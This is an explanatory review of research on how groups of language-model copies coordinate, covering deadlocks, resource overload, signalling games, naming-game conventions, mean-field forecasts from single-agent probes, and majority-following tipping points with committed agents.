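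A forecast of the deadlocks would need to include how the agents behave once they hold a fork or find one missing, as well as their opening move. After one step, every fork is taken only if all five philosophers grabbed on the same side. If each grabs left with probability *a* and right with probability *b*, this happens with probability *a*⁵ + *b*⁵, which is the matching rule for five copies. A deadlock rate of 90% would need *a* to be about 0.98. Ten philosophers with the same tendency would still deadlock on the first step 81% of the time, but Gemini 2.5 Flash deadlocked in only 10% of runs at a table of ten. The opening move can't explain both results unless the copies also open differently at a larger table.

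In a simpler test by Yuan and colleagues, two copies of a model had ten steps to collect eight coloured balls, and a ball counted only if exactly one of them selected it. Agents that chose among the remaining balls at random would need fewer than six steps on average. At temperature 0, the copies never finished. They chose the same ball, revised their choice in the same way and collided again. Labelling one agent "Leader" and the other "Follower" didn't help, because the labels don't determine which ball each agent should take.

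Each agent can try to avoid its partner's choice by predicting it and choosing something else, but identical agents can make the same prediction. If both expect the other to take the red ball, both switch to blue and both predictions are wrong. In the experiment, agents predicted their partner's choice with over 90% accuracy when they had to choose the same ball, but with only about 30% accuracy when they had to choose different ones. Prediction still raised the success rate in the second case, since even a wrong guess can lead the agents to choose different balls.

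This may also be why a similar prompt worked so well for the philosophers. Five philosophers escape the first-step deadlock as soon as one of them acts differently, whereas agents dividing up targets must all choose different ones. Yuan and colleagues got better results when each agent first worked out a division of labour from the scene and then took the part that matched its role. Across their tests with balls, survey areas and household searches, success rose from 71.1% with mutual prediction to 99.6%. They designed both the method and these tests, but the method also did best on two established benchmarks.

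### Overloading a shared resource

Many shared resources need neither full agreement nor full separation. A server may cope with requests from half the agents but fail if more of them call at once. If each of *N* copies independently makes a request with probability *p*, and the resource can serve *C* of them, the probability of overload is

$$P(\text{overload})=\sum_{k=C+1}^{N}\binom{N}{k}p^k(1-p)^{N-k}.$$

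Setting *p* to *C*/*N* makes average demand equal to capacity, but this policy still overloads the resource 25.9% of the time with three agents and one place, and 31.25% of the time with four agents and two places.

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, compared language models with this policy in groups of three or four. An agent gained a point if it made a request and the resource did not overload, or if it stayed away and the resource did, and lost a point otherwise. Groups of larger models overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds and groups of smaller models in 53.8%. The agents played repeatedly and saw recent attendance, so these figures do not come from one-shot choices. Some agents also had different personality prompts, and Mori and Johnson acknowledge that they did not fully control the comparison between larger and smaller models.

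They attribute the overload to similar reasoning, which leads agents to make requests at the same time. But three independent agents that each made a request about two times in three would overload a single place as often as the larger models did. The scoring also rewards making more requests than the random policy does. With three agents and one place, an agent does equally well by requesting or not when the others each request half the time, and at that rate the place is overloaded in 50% of rounds. An offline probe could help separate these explanations. If the measured *p* predicts the overload rate, the agents are making requests too often, but if the live rate is higher than predicted, their choices are probably correlated.

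### Signals without an agreed meaning

Some tasks require one agent to act on another's signal without the two having agreed on what it means. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues studied this in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) with a game called Cat & Dog. Alice sees either a cat or a dog. Bob, behind a wall, must say which it is, and the pair gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch on a light on Bob's side, leave it off, or give up 5 points to remove the wall so that Bob sees the animal. Either player can also end the game for a small reward.

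Signalling would work perfectly if both players assumed that "light on" means cat, or if both assumed the opposite. If Bob reads the signal correctly with probability *q*, signalling earns 20*q* − 10 points on average, while removing the wall always earns 5. Signalling is better only if *q* is above 0.75, so partners with no shared convention should remove the wall.

The researchers gave single models fixed situations from the game, in both roles, and repeated each situation 100 times. As Alice, Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral 14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking switched on the light whichever animal they saw, so the light gave Bob no information. A researcher can work out from this, without running a pair, that a Bob who always guesses will be right half the time and score zero on average. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo 3 32B Think, played the safe strategy. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on" to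 mean "cat" and did well with copies of itself, but it failed with GPT-5.2, which treated the opposite meaning as natural.

New labels changed the models' choices even though the payoffs stayed the same. When Hayler and colleagues replaced "light on" and "light off" with red and blue lights, the GPT models removed the wall more often, and Qwen3-14B and OLMo removed it less often. Translating the game into German made Qwen3-14B more likely to end it at once. The researchers also told the models that they were playing with an identical instance of themselves. GPT-5.2's rate of removing the wall then fell from about 75% to about 5%. It almost always switched on the light instead, as though the two copies shared a convention, although they had none.

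Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 failed often in seven of nine such simple tasks. A short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions reduced failures in six tasks for Grok and five for GPT-5.2. With it, the agents consistently removed the wall in Cat & Dog. But the same instruction made the agents too cautious in games where they had time to build a convention.

Hayler and colleagues then tried a reduced version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. As in the simple game, most failures came from conventions that only one player assumed. For example, a player might take a hint as an instruction to play the card when their partner had not meant it that way. The researchers describe success in their simple games as necessary but not sufficient, so a model that succeeds at Cat & Dog may still play Hanabi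 badly. The ranking of models may also differ between the two games. Qwen3-14B did better at Cat & Dog than the far larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking, but in an earlier Hanabi benchmark they discuss, stronger models scored higher when different models played together. The best agents in that benchmark averaged about 15 points, compared with more than 20 for experienced human players, even though software made some of the deductions for them.

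## Isolated preferences and the conventions that groups adopt

When copies of a model choose only once, a researcher can calculate the group's result from one copy's probabilities. Copies that meet repeatedly and remember earlier meetings are harder to forecast, because each choice depends on what happened before. Researchers study this case with the naming game, in which agents meet in pairs and try to say the same word. If the whole group comes to use one word through these repeated interactions, and other words would have worked equally well, that word is a convention. The handshake is a human example, since a bow would work as well if everybody bowed.

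### How the naming game works

With two words, say Q and M, a typical version for language models goes as follows:

1. Software picks two agents at random from the group.
2. Each agent receives a prompt with the rules, the two permitted words and a record of its last few encounters. The record lists the agent's own word, its partner's word and the points for each encounter.
3. Both agents choose a word at the same time.
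4. If the words match, each agent gains 100 points. If they differ, each loses 50.
5. Each agent's record gains the new encounter and, once it is full, drops the oldest one. The software then picks the next pair.

The prompt describes a game between two players and doesn't mention a larger group. Agents earn points only for matching their current partner, so no agent gains anything from agreement across the group. One pair can match on Q while another matches on M, and the difference shows up only when members of the two pairs play each other.

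A researcher measures the isolated preference by sending the prompt with an empty record. The answer predicts the first encounter. What it implies about the eventual convention depends on how agents respond to matches and mismatches.

### A neutral start with a certain end

The smallest example needs three rules and a memory of one encounter. An agent with an empty memory chooses word A with probability 0.5. After a match, it repeats the word that worked. After a mismatch, it chooses A with probability 0.7, whichever word it used before.

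Suppose that the group is large and everyone plays once per round, and let *p* be the share of agents that choose A. An agent and its partner both choose A with probability *p*², and the agent then repeats A. They choose different words with probability 2*p*(1−*p*), and the agent then chooses A with probability 0.7. If both chose B, the agent repeats B. The share that chooses A in the next round is therefore

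$$p'=p^2+0.7\cdot 2p(1-p)=p+0.4\,p(1-p).$$

The share choosing A rises from 0.50 to 0.60, 0.70, 0.78, 0.85 and 0.90, and continues towards 1. Testing the model offline with an empty memory would show no preference, yet a large group of its copies always settles on A. A second prompt that describes a mismatch would show why.

If *r* is the probability of choosing A after a mismatch, the formula becomes *p*′ = *p* + (2*r* − 1)*p*(1−*p*). A's share rises when *r* is above one half and falls when it is below, wherever the group starts. If agents with an empty memory choose A only 20% of the time and *r* = 0.7, A's share passes one half after four rounds and the group still ends up on A. The isolated preference affects only how long this takes. If *r* is exactly one half, the share doesn't tend to rise or fall, and the outcome depends on chance.

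### Bias that single agents don't show

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, ran the game with live agents. They formed groups of 24 copies of one model, gave each copy a memory of five encounters, and shuffled the list of permitted words for every prompt. They tested the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ten letters to choose from, groups of every model settled on one letter, and all except Llama 2 did so by round 15. Groups of 200 agents also agreed, as did groups choosing from all 26 letters.

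Some letters won much more often than others, although all were equally good, and the favourites differed between models. Isolated preferences explain part of this. When Ashery and colleagues offered the whole alphabet, groups always settled on the letter A, which single agents also chose overwhelmingly. But with ten letters that did not include A, groups of Llama 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still favoured particular letters, even though single copies of these models showed no significant preference. That evidence is thin, with only 20 group runs for Llama 2 and 27 for Claude.

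The experiment with only Q and M is a clearer test. Ashery and colleagues collected 10,000 first choices from each model (5,000 from Llama 3), and none of the four models' choices deviated significantly from an even split. They then ran 40 groups per model, and for each model one letter became the convention more often than the other. They call that letter the strong convention and the other the weak convention.

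In their preprint of the same title, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) list how Llama 3.1 responded to its first few encounters. The table below pairs each response that leads to M with the corresponding response that leads to Q. In the last row, the agent had switched words between the two mismatches.

| What the agent does | Probability when this means choosing M | Probability when this means choosing Q |
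|---|---|---|
| Makes its first choice | 0.508 | 0.492 |
| Repeats its word after a match | 0.990 | 0.997 |
| Switches to its partner's word after a mismatch | 0.951 | 0.995 |
| Repeats its word after two matches | 0.999 | 0.989 |
| Repeats its new word after a mismatch and then a match | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Switches after a match and then a mismatch | 0.936 | 0.841 |
| Returns to its first word after two mismatches | 0.848 | 0.451 |

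If the model treated the letters alike, the two columns would be equal. They are close for the first choice and after matches, but differ widely in the last two rows, where the most recent encounter failed. As in the worked example, the model favours one option after a failure.

Suppose one agent starts with Q and another starts with M, both then switch, and both fail again. The agent that started with M now chooses M with probability 0.848, and the one that started with Q chooses M with probability 0.549. If these two meet, they agree on M with probability 0.47 and on Q with probability 0.07. Once they agree, both almost always keep choosing that word.

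Averaged over equally likely memories, the model chose M with probability 0.508 at the first encounter, 0.487 at the second and 0.563 at the third. Only the last differs significantly from one half. Testing the model with an empty memory and then with every possible single encounter would therefore have shown no bias on average. Ashery and colleagues regard 0.563 as a conservative estimate, because some partners in a live group have already played more encounters and lean further towards M.

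The bias also affects how long a convention lasts. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents that started in full agreement on the weak letter drifted to the strong one by themselves. With the other models, overturning a convention required some committed agents.

### Do the models already know the game?

Language models have probably seen some of the many published papers on coordination games in training. Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argue in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* that this could explain the conventions that groups of models adopt. Data leakage means that test material has entered the training data, so a model can reproduce a known result. They call the two explanations "observationally equivalent" because the groups would behave the same way whether their conventions emerged from interaction or came from leakage, so we cannot tell which is right by watching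 the groups agree.

Barrie and Törnberg tested whether 14 models recognised the game from its rules. They asked whether the setup resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would end. They asked each model these questions ten times, had GPT-4.1 classify the answers, and checked its classifications by hand. Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful word. The models were less reliable at predicting convergence on one word, though many did predict it.

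Barrie and Törnberg also object to a rule in the simulation code. In the classic naming game, each agent keeps a list of words it has heard and, after a match, deletes every word except the one that matched. A match therefore makes further matches on that word more likely, whatever the language model does. They argue that it is trivial for a model to pick the same word afterwards.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), the three researchers defend the cutting rule as a standard part of the naming game. They add that the rule treats all words alike, so it can't explain why one word wins more often. To address the leakage claim, they asked each model whether it was facing one player or a whole population, and every model tested answered one player every time. A model that takes the game for a two-player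 game would repeat the first word that worked. If all agents did this rigidly, different pairs would settle on different words and the group would never agree.

The worked example weakens the point about locking in. Its agents always repeat a successful word and reconsider only after a mismatch, yet the whole group still converges. Knowing the standard advice could therefore help a group agree even if every agent thinks it has only one partner. Barrie and Törnberg are right that agreement alone doesn't rule this out.

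The reply is stronger on which word wins. A model could learn from the literature on coordination games to repeat a successful word, but that literature gives no reason to prefer M to Q. Ashery and colleagues add that the favoured word varies between models, that committed agents can overturn a convention, and that Llama 3.1 groups sometimes abandon one without any pressure. Agents that were only carrying out a known strategy would keep a word that works. These results are hard to explain by a model remembering how the experiment is supposed to end. They don't show that training data are irrelevant, because a preference for M after two failures must come from the model's training. Ashery and colleagues accept that contamination is a serious problem elsewhere. In their informal tests with the ultimatum game, where one player offers a split of money and the other accepts or rejects it, most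 models gave the literature as the basis for their choices.

A later experiment suggests that agents can agree without negotiating, simply because they share a preference from the start. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran a naming game on twelve small open models, with ten names and groups of 24 agents. Six models met his test for a convention after 50 encounters, the earliest point at which the test could detect one. He had full records for five of the six, and in all five, both agents chose the first name on the list in every one of the first 20 encounters.

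All the agents had seen the names in the same order, so Bin Tareaf then gave each agent its own shuffled list. The same five models still settled on the same name, but needed 75 to 129 encounters, which suggests that the fixed order had hidden negotiation between the agents. Another model, Qwen2.5 7B, reached agreement in only two of three runs and took 14 to 24 times as long as before. Bin Tareaf also asked the models whether they recognised the experiments, and their answers did not predict their behaviour. Ashery and colleagues had shuffled their lists from the beginning, and in the test with Q and M, first choices split evenly, so neither list order nor a shared first preference can explain the bias they found there.

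For forecasting, whether a model responds the same way in the probe and in the group matters more than where the response comes from. If a model learned from published papers to repeat a successful word, an offline probe will detect that habit. The source matters more when a researcher wants to draw conclusions about people, or about a task that doesn't resemble a known game. Small changes to the prompt are a more immediate problem. When Bin Tareaf presented the description of the agent's character as a table instead of a sentence, the share of runs in which groups of Phi-3 formed a convention fell from 90% to zero. Two of the twelve models never formed a convention under the standard prompt, but one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, always did when the prompt described the agent as self-interested.

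### A forecast from every possible memory

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli later worked with Romualdo Pastor-Satorras on a way to calculate a group's convention from a single copy of the model. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, which lists Ashery as Ariel Flint, they used GPT-4o, Phi-4, Llama 3.1 70B and QwQ-32B, a Qwen model. Each agent chose between two words and remembered its last five encounters.

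The first step uses the table of token-score readings, which gives the probability *q* that the model says the first word for each of the 1,365 possible memories.

In the second step, ordinary software plays the game using the table. It picks two simulated agents, looks up *q* for each one's memory, draws their words at random with those probabilities and updates both memories. A round has as many encounters as there are agents. The simulation stops when at least 98% of recent encounters were matches, or after 1,000 rounds. No language model takes part, so Flint and colleagues could run thousands of groups, some with more than 10,000 agents. The model they define also has no rule that cuts an agent's list after a match. Nearly all groups still agree, even though both words stay available at every encounter. This result answers the objection about the simulation code better than the reply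 did.

The third step replaces the simulated agents with a rate equation, a mean-field calculation that describes how the mix of memories in a very large group changes over time. Let *x*ₖ be the share of agents with memory *k*. Let *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) be the probability that an agent with memory *i* has memory *k* after meeting an agent with memory *j*. Then

$$\frac{dx_k}{dt}=\sum_{i,j}P_k(i,j)\,x_i\,x_j-x_k.$$

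The sum adds the agents that end an encounter with memory *k*. The last term removes the agents that had this memory before the encounter. The probabilities *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) come from the table. For example, if the two agents say the first word with probabilities *q*ᵢ and *q*ⱼ, both say it with probability *q*ᵢ*q*ⱼ, and each then adds a match on that word to its memory. Each of the 1,365 memories has one equation, and a computer solves the equations together, starting with every agent's memory empty.

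The group is in a uniform state when all agents remember five matches on the same word. This state is a fixed point only if an agent with such a memory always repeats the word. Flint and colleagues tested its stability by computing the eigenvalues of the linearised equations, which give the rates at which small disturbances grow or shrink. The convention is stable if the largest eigenvalue is negative.

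For GPT-4o and Phi-4, both uniform states were stable for all eleven word pairs tested. The isolated preference can then matter even in a very large group, because it helps determine which state the group moves towards. For Llama 3.1, both states were stable for only two of the eleven pairs. For six others, only one was stable, as in the worked example, so a large group should end up in that state even if its agents first prefer the other word.

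### How closely the table matched live groups

For Phi-4, the table's readings agreed with the model's generated answers for nearly all memories of three encounters. Flint and colleagues also compared simulated groups with live groups of several sizes, using Phi-4 with "her" and "his", Phi-4 with "husband" and "wife", and Llama 3.1 with "straight" and "gay". In all three cases, the share of groups that settled on a given word was similar in the simulated and live groups.

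These comparisons can't rule out moderate errors. Each point compares 50 live runs for Phi-4, or 20 for Llama 3.1, with 1,000 simulated runs. With 20 live runs, a true gap of 10 percentage points would usually go undetected. Flint and colleagues did not make this comparison for GPT-4o or QwQ-32B, so the group results for those two models are forecasts from the table.

### Amplified, induced and reversed preferences

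The eleven word pairs came mostly from an earlier dataset for measuring social bias in language models. For each pair and model, Flint and colleagues simulated 1,000 groups of 24 and compared the convention with the preference of a single agent. They found three kinds of mismatch, which they illustrate with Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o:

| Word pair | Preference of a single agent | Word that groups favour |
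|---|---|---|
| American, Mexican | Mexican | Mexican, more strongly |
| White, African | Neutral | African |
| straight, gay | straight | gay |

Interaction amplifies a preference in the first case, creates one in the second, and reverses one in the third. A researcher who predicted the convention from the isolated preference would get the direction right only in the first case.

Single agents of QwQ-32B were close to neutral, but groups of them ranged from hardly biased to strongly biased, depending on the word pair. Groups of GPT-4o showed only mild biases at this group size, while groups of Llama 3.1 almost always settled on the same word for a given pair. Single agents of all four models had nearly the same preference between "her" and "his", yet groups of QwQ-32B and Phi-4 favoured "her" while groups of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 favoured "his".

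Flint and colleagues also used the classic naming game to calculate what would happen if agents kept a fixed preference whatever they remembered. In this calculation, agents that knew both words chose between them with a constant probability. The results were closest for Phi-4, but were still far off for five of the eleven pairs. A forecast therefore needs to include a model's responses to remembered encounters as well as its isolated preference.

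### Why group size matters

The worked example shows how the same agents can give different results in small and large groups. Suppose that only two agents play, with the same three rules. They match on the first try with probability 0.5, and each word is then equally likely. After a mismatch, both choose A with probability 0.49 and both choose B with probability 0.09, and otherwise they try again. They end up on A with probability

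$$0.25+0.5\cdot\frac{0.49}{0.49+0.09}=0.67.$$

A large group always ends up on A, even if the agents first choose A only 20% of the time. A pair with the same initial preference settles on A with probability 0.31, so it usually adopts B, the option the agents prefer in isolation.

In a small group, a few lucky matches can decide which convention the group adopts before the agents' response to failure has had much effect. Luck matters less in larger groups. If each agent is equally likely to choose either option at first, the share choosing A in the first round typically differs from one half by 0.10 among 24 agents, but by only 0.005 among 10,000.

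Flint and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of groups that settled on "African" rose from 0.626 to 0.720, 0.981 and 1.00 as group size increased. Small groups agreed on one word or the other within a few rounds. In larger groups, the runs that ended on "White" took longer than the rest, and at the largest size no runs ended on "White".

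The group size at which the result becomes certain varied widely. Two agents were enough for Llama 3.1 with "short" and "tall", while QwQ-32B with "Black" and "White" still gave mixed results at around 10,000. For "straight" and "gay", Llama 3.1 groups reversed the isolated preference only when they had six or more agents. A developer who tests five copies could therefore see the opposite of what fifty would do. She can use the table to simulate both sizes without querying the model again, and the rate equation to find the result for very large groups.

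Large groups of Llama 3.1 often failed to agree on one word when choosing between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more". The rate equation also produced lasting mixtures for these pairs. For "less" and "more", agreement on either word was unstable, so any small disturbance would move the group away from it. A few small groups of QwQ-32B failed to agree on "husband" or "wife".

### Two acceptance rates

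A full table becomes impractical when agents have long memories. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) instead describes an agent with two numbers. It uses a game closer to the classic version, in which each agent keeps a list of words. One agent, the speaker, proposes a word from its list. The listener, a language model, sees its own list and the proposed word, and answers yes or no. After a yes, both agents discard every other word. After a no, the listener adds the word if it isn't already on its list.

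The first number, π, is the probability that the listener says yes when the word is already on its list. The second, φ, is the probability that it says yes when the word isn't on its list. In the classic game, π is 1 and φ is 0. With a low π, agents often fail to settle on a word they share. With a high φ, listeners often replace their lists with an unfamiliar word.

To find out when one word takes over, De Nobili and colleagues consider a large group with two words, A and B. Let *u* be the share of agents that know only A minus the share that know only B, and let *z* be the share that know both. Adding up the effects of all possible meetings gives

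$$\frac{du}{dt}=\frac{z}{2}\,(3\pi-2\phi-1)\,u.$$

If the expression in brackets is positive, the word that is ahead increases its lead. This requires π to exceed (1 + 2φ)/3. A listener that never accepts unfamiliar words needs a π above one third, while one that accepts them a quarter of the time needs a π above one half. The two rates predict whether a large group will move towards agreement and, roughly, how strongly. They can't predict which word wins, because they are the same for A and B, so only the current lead matters. Modelling the preferences that Flint and colleagues found would require separate rates for each word.

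De Nobili and colleagues measured the rates in groups of 150 agents at temperatures from 0.05 to 2.0:

| Model | π from lowest to highest temperature | φ | Value of 3π − 2φ − 1 | Effect of temperature on agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | About 1 throughout | Close to 0 after a brief early rise | About 2 | Almost none |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0 to 0.55 | Up to 0.50 early on at temperature 2.0, then falling | Falls, and is negative early on at 2.0 | About four times slower at 2.0 |
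| Phi-3 14B | 0.75 to 0.30 | Close to 0 | 1.25 to −0.1 | Slowest at 0.05 |

The formula fits Mistral and Llama well, but not Phi-3. At temperature 2.0, Phi-3 falls just below the boundary, so its groups should not move towards agreement, yet they reached agreement. De Nobili and colleagues suggest that the boundary is sharp only in much larger groups. At temperature 0.05, Phi-3 is well above the boundary, but its agents built up lists averaging more than 30 words and had not agreed when the simulation ended after 175,000 encounters. The formula assumes only two words, so it can't account for such long lists.

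The prompt's wording may also have lowered π. The prompt contains the listener's current word list and a question about whether to add the proposed word. If the word is already on the list, "no" is a sensible answer, but the simulation counts it as a failure to agree. De Nobili and colleagues acknowledge that another wording could shift both rates, but they did not test one.

They say that a designer could measure the two rates offline with a few prompts before deployment. They have not tested this, because their own values came from live groups. Offline measurement should be easiest for Mistral, whose rates hardly change. For Llama at high temperature, φ fell from about one half as the group became more orderly, so the measured value would depend on the words and lists in the prompt.

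## Majority-following and tipping points

The two acceptance rates show whether a group will agree on a word, but not which word it will choose. Forecasting the choice requires one number for how strongly a model follows other agents and another for which option it favors. De Marzo and colleagues get both numbers from a single curve. In their simulations, 50 copies of a model each supported one of two opposing opinions. At each step, software picked one agent at random and gave it a list of the other 49 agents' opinions. The agent's answer replaced its old opinion.

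Each agent saw a list of all the other agents' opinions, but it kept no memory and was not shown its own previous opinion. This setting suits offline probes unusually well because a live agent has no information about the group beyond the list. The names are random and the order is shuffled, so a researcher can give a single copy of the model an equivalent prompt by inventing a list with the same split of opinions.

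### The response curve

Let *m* be the balance of opinion, which is the share of agents that support A minus the share that support B. It is 1 when everyone supports A, 0 when the group is evenly split and −1 when everyone supports B. A split of 60 to 40 in favour of A gives 0.2. De Marzo and colleagues fit the probability that an agent chooses A with the formula

$$P(m)=\tfrac12\left[1+\tanh\big(\beta(m+h)\big)\right].$$

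The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1 and passes through zero. The number β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority. At β = 0 the agent answers at random regardless of the list, and at a very high β it nearly always joins the larger side. The number *h* is the model's bias towards A, on the same scale as *m*. An agent with *h* = 0.1 is equally likely to choose A or B when B leads by ten percentage points (*m* = −0.1).

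Rewriting the formula in log-odds gives a straight line:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=2\beta(m+h).$$

Two measured probabilities are therefore enough to calculate β and *h*, and any further points can be used to check whether the line is straight. De Marzo and colleagues measured the curve for nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, and the formula fitted almost all of them well.

The bias *h* describes how a model leans when the prompt lists other agents, and the researchers calculate it from the whole curve. It isn't quite the same as the isolated preference, because a model could lean differently when it sees no list.

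### One stable state or two

To find where a group will settle, count each supporter of A as +1 and each supporter of B as −1. The opinion that an agent gives up is worth *m* on average. Its new opinion is worth 2*P*(*m*) − 1 on average, which equals tanh(β(*m* + *h*)). The balance tends to rise when the second quantity is larger and to fall when it is smaller. It stays put when

$$m=\tanh\big(\beta(m+h)\big).$$

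This is called the self-consistency equation, and its solutions are the fixed points of the group. Physicists use the same equation for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the average direction of the others.

The left side, plotted against *m*, is a diagonal line, and the right side is an S-curve whose steepest slope is β. If β is at most 1, the curve crosses the diagonal once and the group has one stable state. If β is above 1, the curve can cross the diagonal three times. When it does, the outer two crossings are stable and the middle one is the tipping point between them.

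A strong bias can remove the second stable state even when β is high, because it shifts the curve sideways until two of the crossings merge and vanish. Where they merge, the curve just touches the diagonal, so its slope there is 1. The slope at a fixed point is β(1 − *m*²), which gives *m* = ±*s* with

$$s=\sqrt{1-\frac{1}{\beta}}.$$

For a model that leans towards A, the crossings merge on B's side, at *m* = −*s*. Putting this into the self-consistency equation gives −*s* = tanh(β(*h* − *s*)), and solving for *h* gives the boundary

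$$h_c=s-\frac{\operatorname{artanh}(s)}{\beta},$$

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. A group has two stable states if β is above 1 and the bias, in either direction, is smaller than *h*_c. A few values show how much bias it takes to rule out the second state:

| β | Boundary *h*_c | Probability of choosing the favoured option at the boundary, when the others are evenly split |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.047 | 0.53 |
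| 1.5 | 0.138 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.266 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.434 | 0.93 |

With β = 3, a group of copies can get stuck on B even if each copy chooses A more than 90% of the time when the others are evenly split. With β = 1.2, choosing A 53% of the time at an even split is enough to prevent this. Agents can also follow the majority without creating a second stable state, as in the alert task, where the fitted model has only one.

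### Two models that give the same answer

Suppose that one model has β = 2 and *h* = 0.1, and another has β = 0.8 and *h* = 0.25. Multiplying β by *h* gives 0.2 in both cases, so both models choose A with probability 0.60 when the others are evenly split. A developer who asks only this question would conclude that the models are the same. Varying the split separates them:

| Share of the others that support A | 0% | 20% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
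|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model chooses A (β = 2, *h* = 0.1) | 3% | 12% | 40% | 60% | 77% | 94% | 99% |
| Second model chooses A (β = 0.8, *h* = 0.25) | 23% | 36% | 52% | 60% | 67% | 80% | 88% |

A group will move toward A if the table entry is higher than the share at the top of its column, and away from A if it is lower. When 20% of the first model's copies support A, the next agent chooses A only 12% of the time, so support shrinks. At 60% support, the next agent chooses A 77% of the time, so support grows. Solving the self-consistency equation gives stable states at *m* = 0.97 and *m* = −0.93, where about 99% and 3% of the agents support A. The tipping point is near *m* = −0.20, or 40% support.

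Copies of the second model choose A more often than its current share of support when that share is below about 79%, and less often when it is above. The group's only stable state is therefore at *m* = 0.58, which it reaches even if every agent starts out supporting B. Once there, about a fifth of the agents support B at any time.

A probe could tell the two models apart using a list on which 20% support A, where their true probabilities of choosing A are 0.12 and 0.36. Only about 45 repeats per model would detect the difference four times in five. A full sweep is still worthwhile, because this calculation assumes that the curve has the tanh shape between the measured points.

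Chance can also decide the outcome for the first model. When groups of 50 copies start with random opinions, about 6% have fewer than 20 supporters of A, which puts them on B's side of the tipping point. In groups of ten, 17% start with fewer than four. The later choices are random too, so some of these groups will cross back. Chance matters less in larger groups, as in the naming games of *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, and a very large group moves to A.

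### Tests with live groups

De Marzo and colleagues first ran groups of Gemma 3 27B with the opinions "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", with 25 runs from each of seven starting balances. Groups that started evenly split always settled on self-identification. When 70% started with biological sex classification, some runs settled on each opinion. When 90% started with it, virtually all runs stayed with it. The outcome also depended on the model and the question. Groups of Gemma 3 27B moved to renewable energy over fossil fuels from every starting balance, and groups of Llama 3.1 8B had only one stable state on the gender question.

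According to the fitted curves, Gemma 3 27B falls inside the boundary, where two stable states exist, for more than 60% of the opinion pairs. The share was about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. These shares may change with the wording of the prompt.

To test the boundary, De Marzo and colleagues drew 20 random pairs of options for each of the nine models and ran ten groups per pair, or 1,800 in all. Each group started with 95% of its agents supporting the option that the model disfavours. Groups inside the boundary generally kept that majority, and groups outside it switched to the favoured option. The results appear in a coloured plot with no count of the exceptions, so it is hard to judge how sharp the boundary is.

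This case was easy to forecast, however. The mean-field shortcut lost little accuracy because every agent responded to the whole group. The agents also had no memory, so earlier encounters could not change their responses. The main remaining source of error is chance. In the first worked example, a group in the lower state has about two supporters of A among 50 agents and would need about 20 to cross the tipping point, so it could stay there for a very long time. Closer to the boundary, the tipping point is nearer to the stable state, and a few unlikely answers may be enough to cross it.

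### Is "misaligned" the right word?

The paper calls a group "misaligned" when it settles on the opposite of what it would choose from an even start. This definition involves no human judgment about which option is better, so a group that would choose tea from an even start is misaligned if it settles on coffee. The 100 pairs of options also include cats and dogs, pizza and pasta, and climate change believer and climate change skeptic.

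In AI safety, alignment usually means that a system behaves as its developers or users intend. De Marzo and colleagues don't check whether a model's bias matches anyone's intentions, and people disagree about the right answer for many of their political pairs. If a model leaned towards a harmful position, its groups would count as misaligned when they settled on the harmless one. "Disfavoured" would be more accurate than "misaligned". The researchers also claim that agents in these groups would pass standard safety evaluations when questioned alone, but they ran no such evaluations.

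Even when a model has a bias that its developer wants, such as accepting climate science, a group of its copies may still hold the opposite position for a long time. Testing one copy alone, or with peers whose positions are evenly split, would not reveal this.

### Committed agents and hysteresis

A group can also reach its disfavoured state because someone pushes it there. De Marzo and colleagues added committed agents to a group of regular ones. Let *z* be the number of committed agents divided by the number of regular agents, and let *c* be 1 if they support A and −1 if they support B. The balance that a regular agent sees is then

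$$M=\frac{m+zc}{1+z},$$

and the self-consistency equation becomes *m* = tanh(β(*M* + *h*)). As *z* grows, the stable state on the opposing side moves towards the tipping point until the two merge. The group then has only one state left and moves to it. Finding the *z* at which this happens takes the same steps as finding *h*_c.

For the model with β = 2 and *h* = 0.1, support for A collapses once *z* exceeds 0.28, which takes 15 committed agents in addition to 50 regular ones. The table shows what the equations give for the regular agents of both example models when 15 agents committed to B join, stay until the group has settled, and then leave:

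| Regular agents that support A | Before | With 15 agents committed to B | After they leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model (β = 2, *h* = 0.1) | 99% | 3% | 3% |
| Second model (β = 0.8, *h* = 0.25) | 79% | 52% | 79% |

The second model's group recovers on its own. The first model's group stays on B, and bringing it back would take six agents committed to A, because its threshold in that direction is 0.11. This is lower than the threshold for moving to B because the bias favours A. Between the two thresholds, identical groups under identical pressure can hold opposite opinions depending on what happened earlier, an effect called hysteresis.

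In live runs, Gemma 3 27B groups that favoured gender self-identification changed sides when 35 committed agents joined 50 regular ones, and did not change back after the committed agents left. On renewable energy, even 225 committed agents had no lasting effect.

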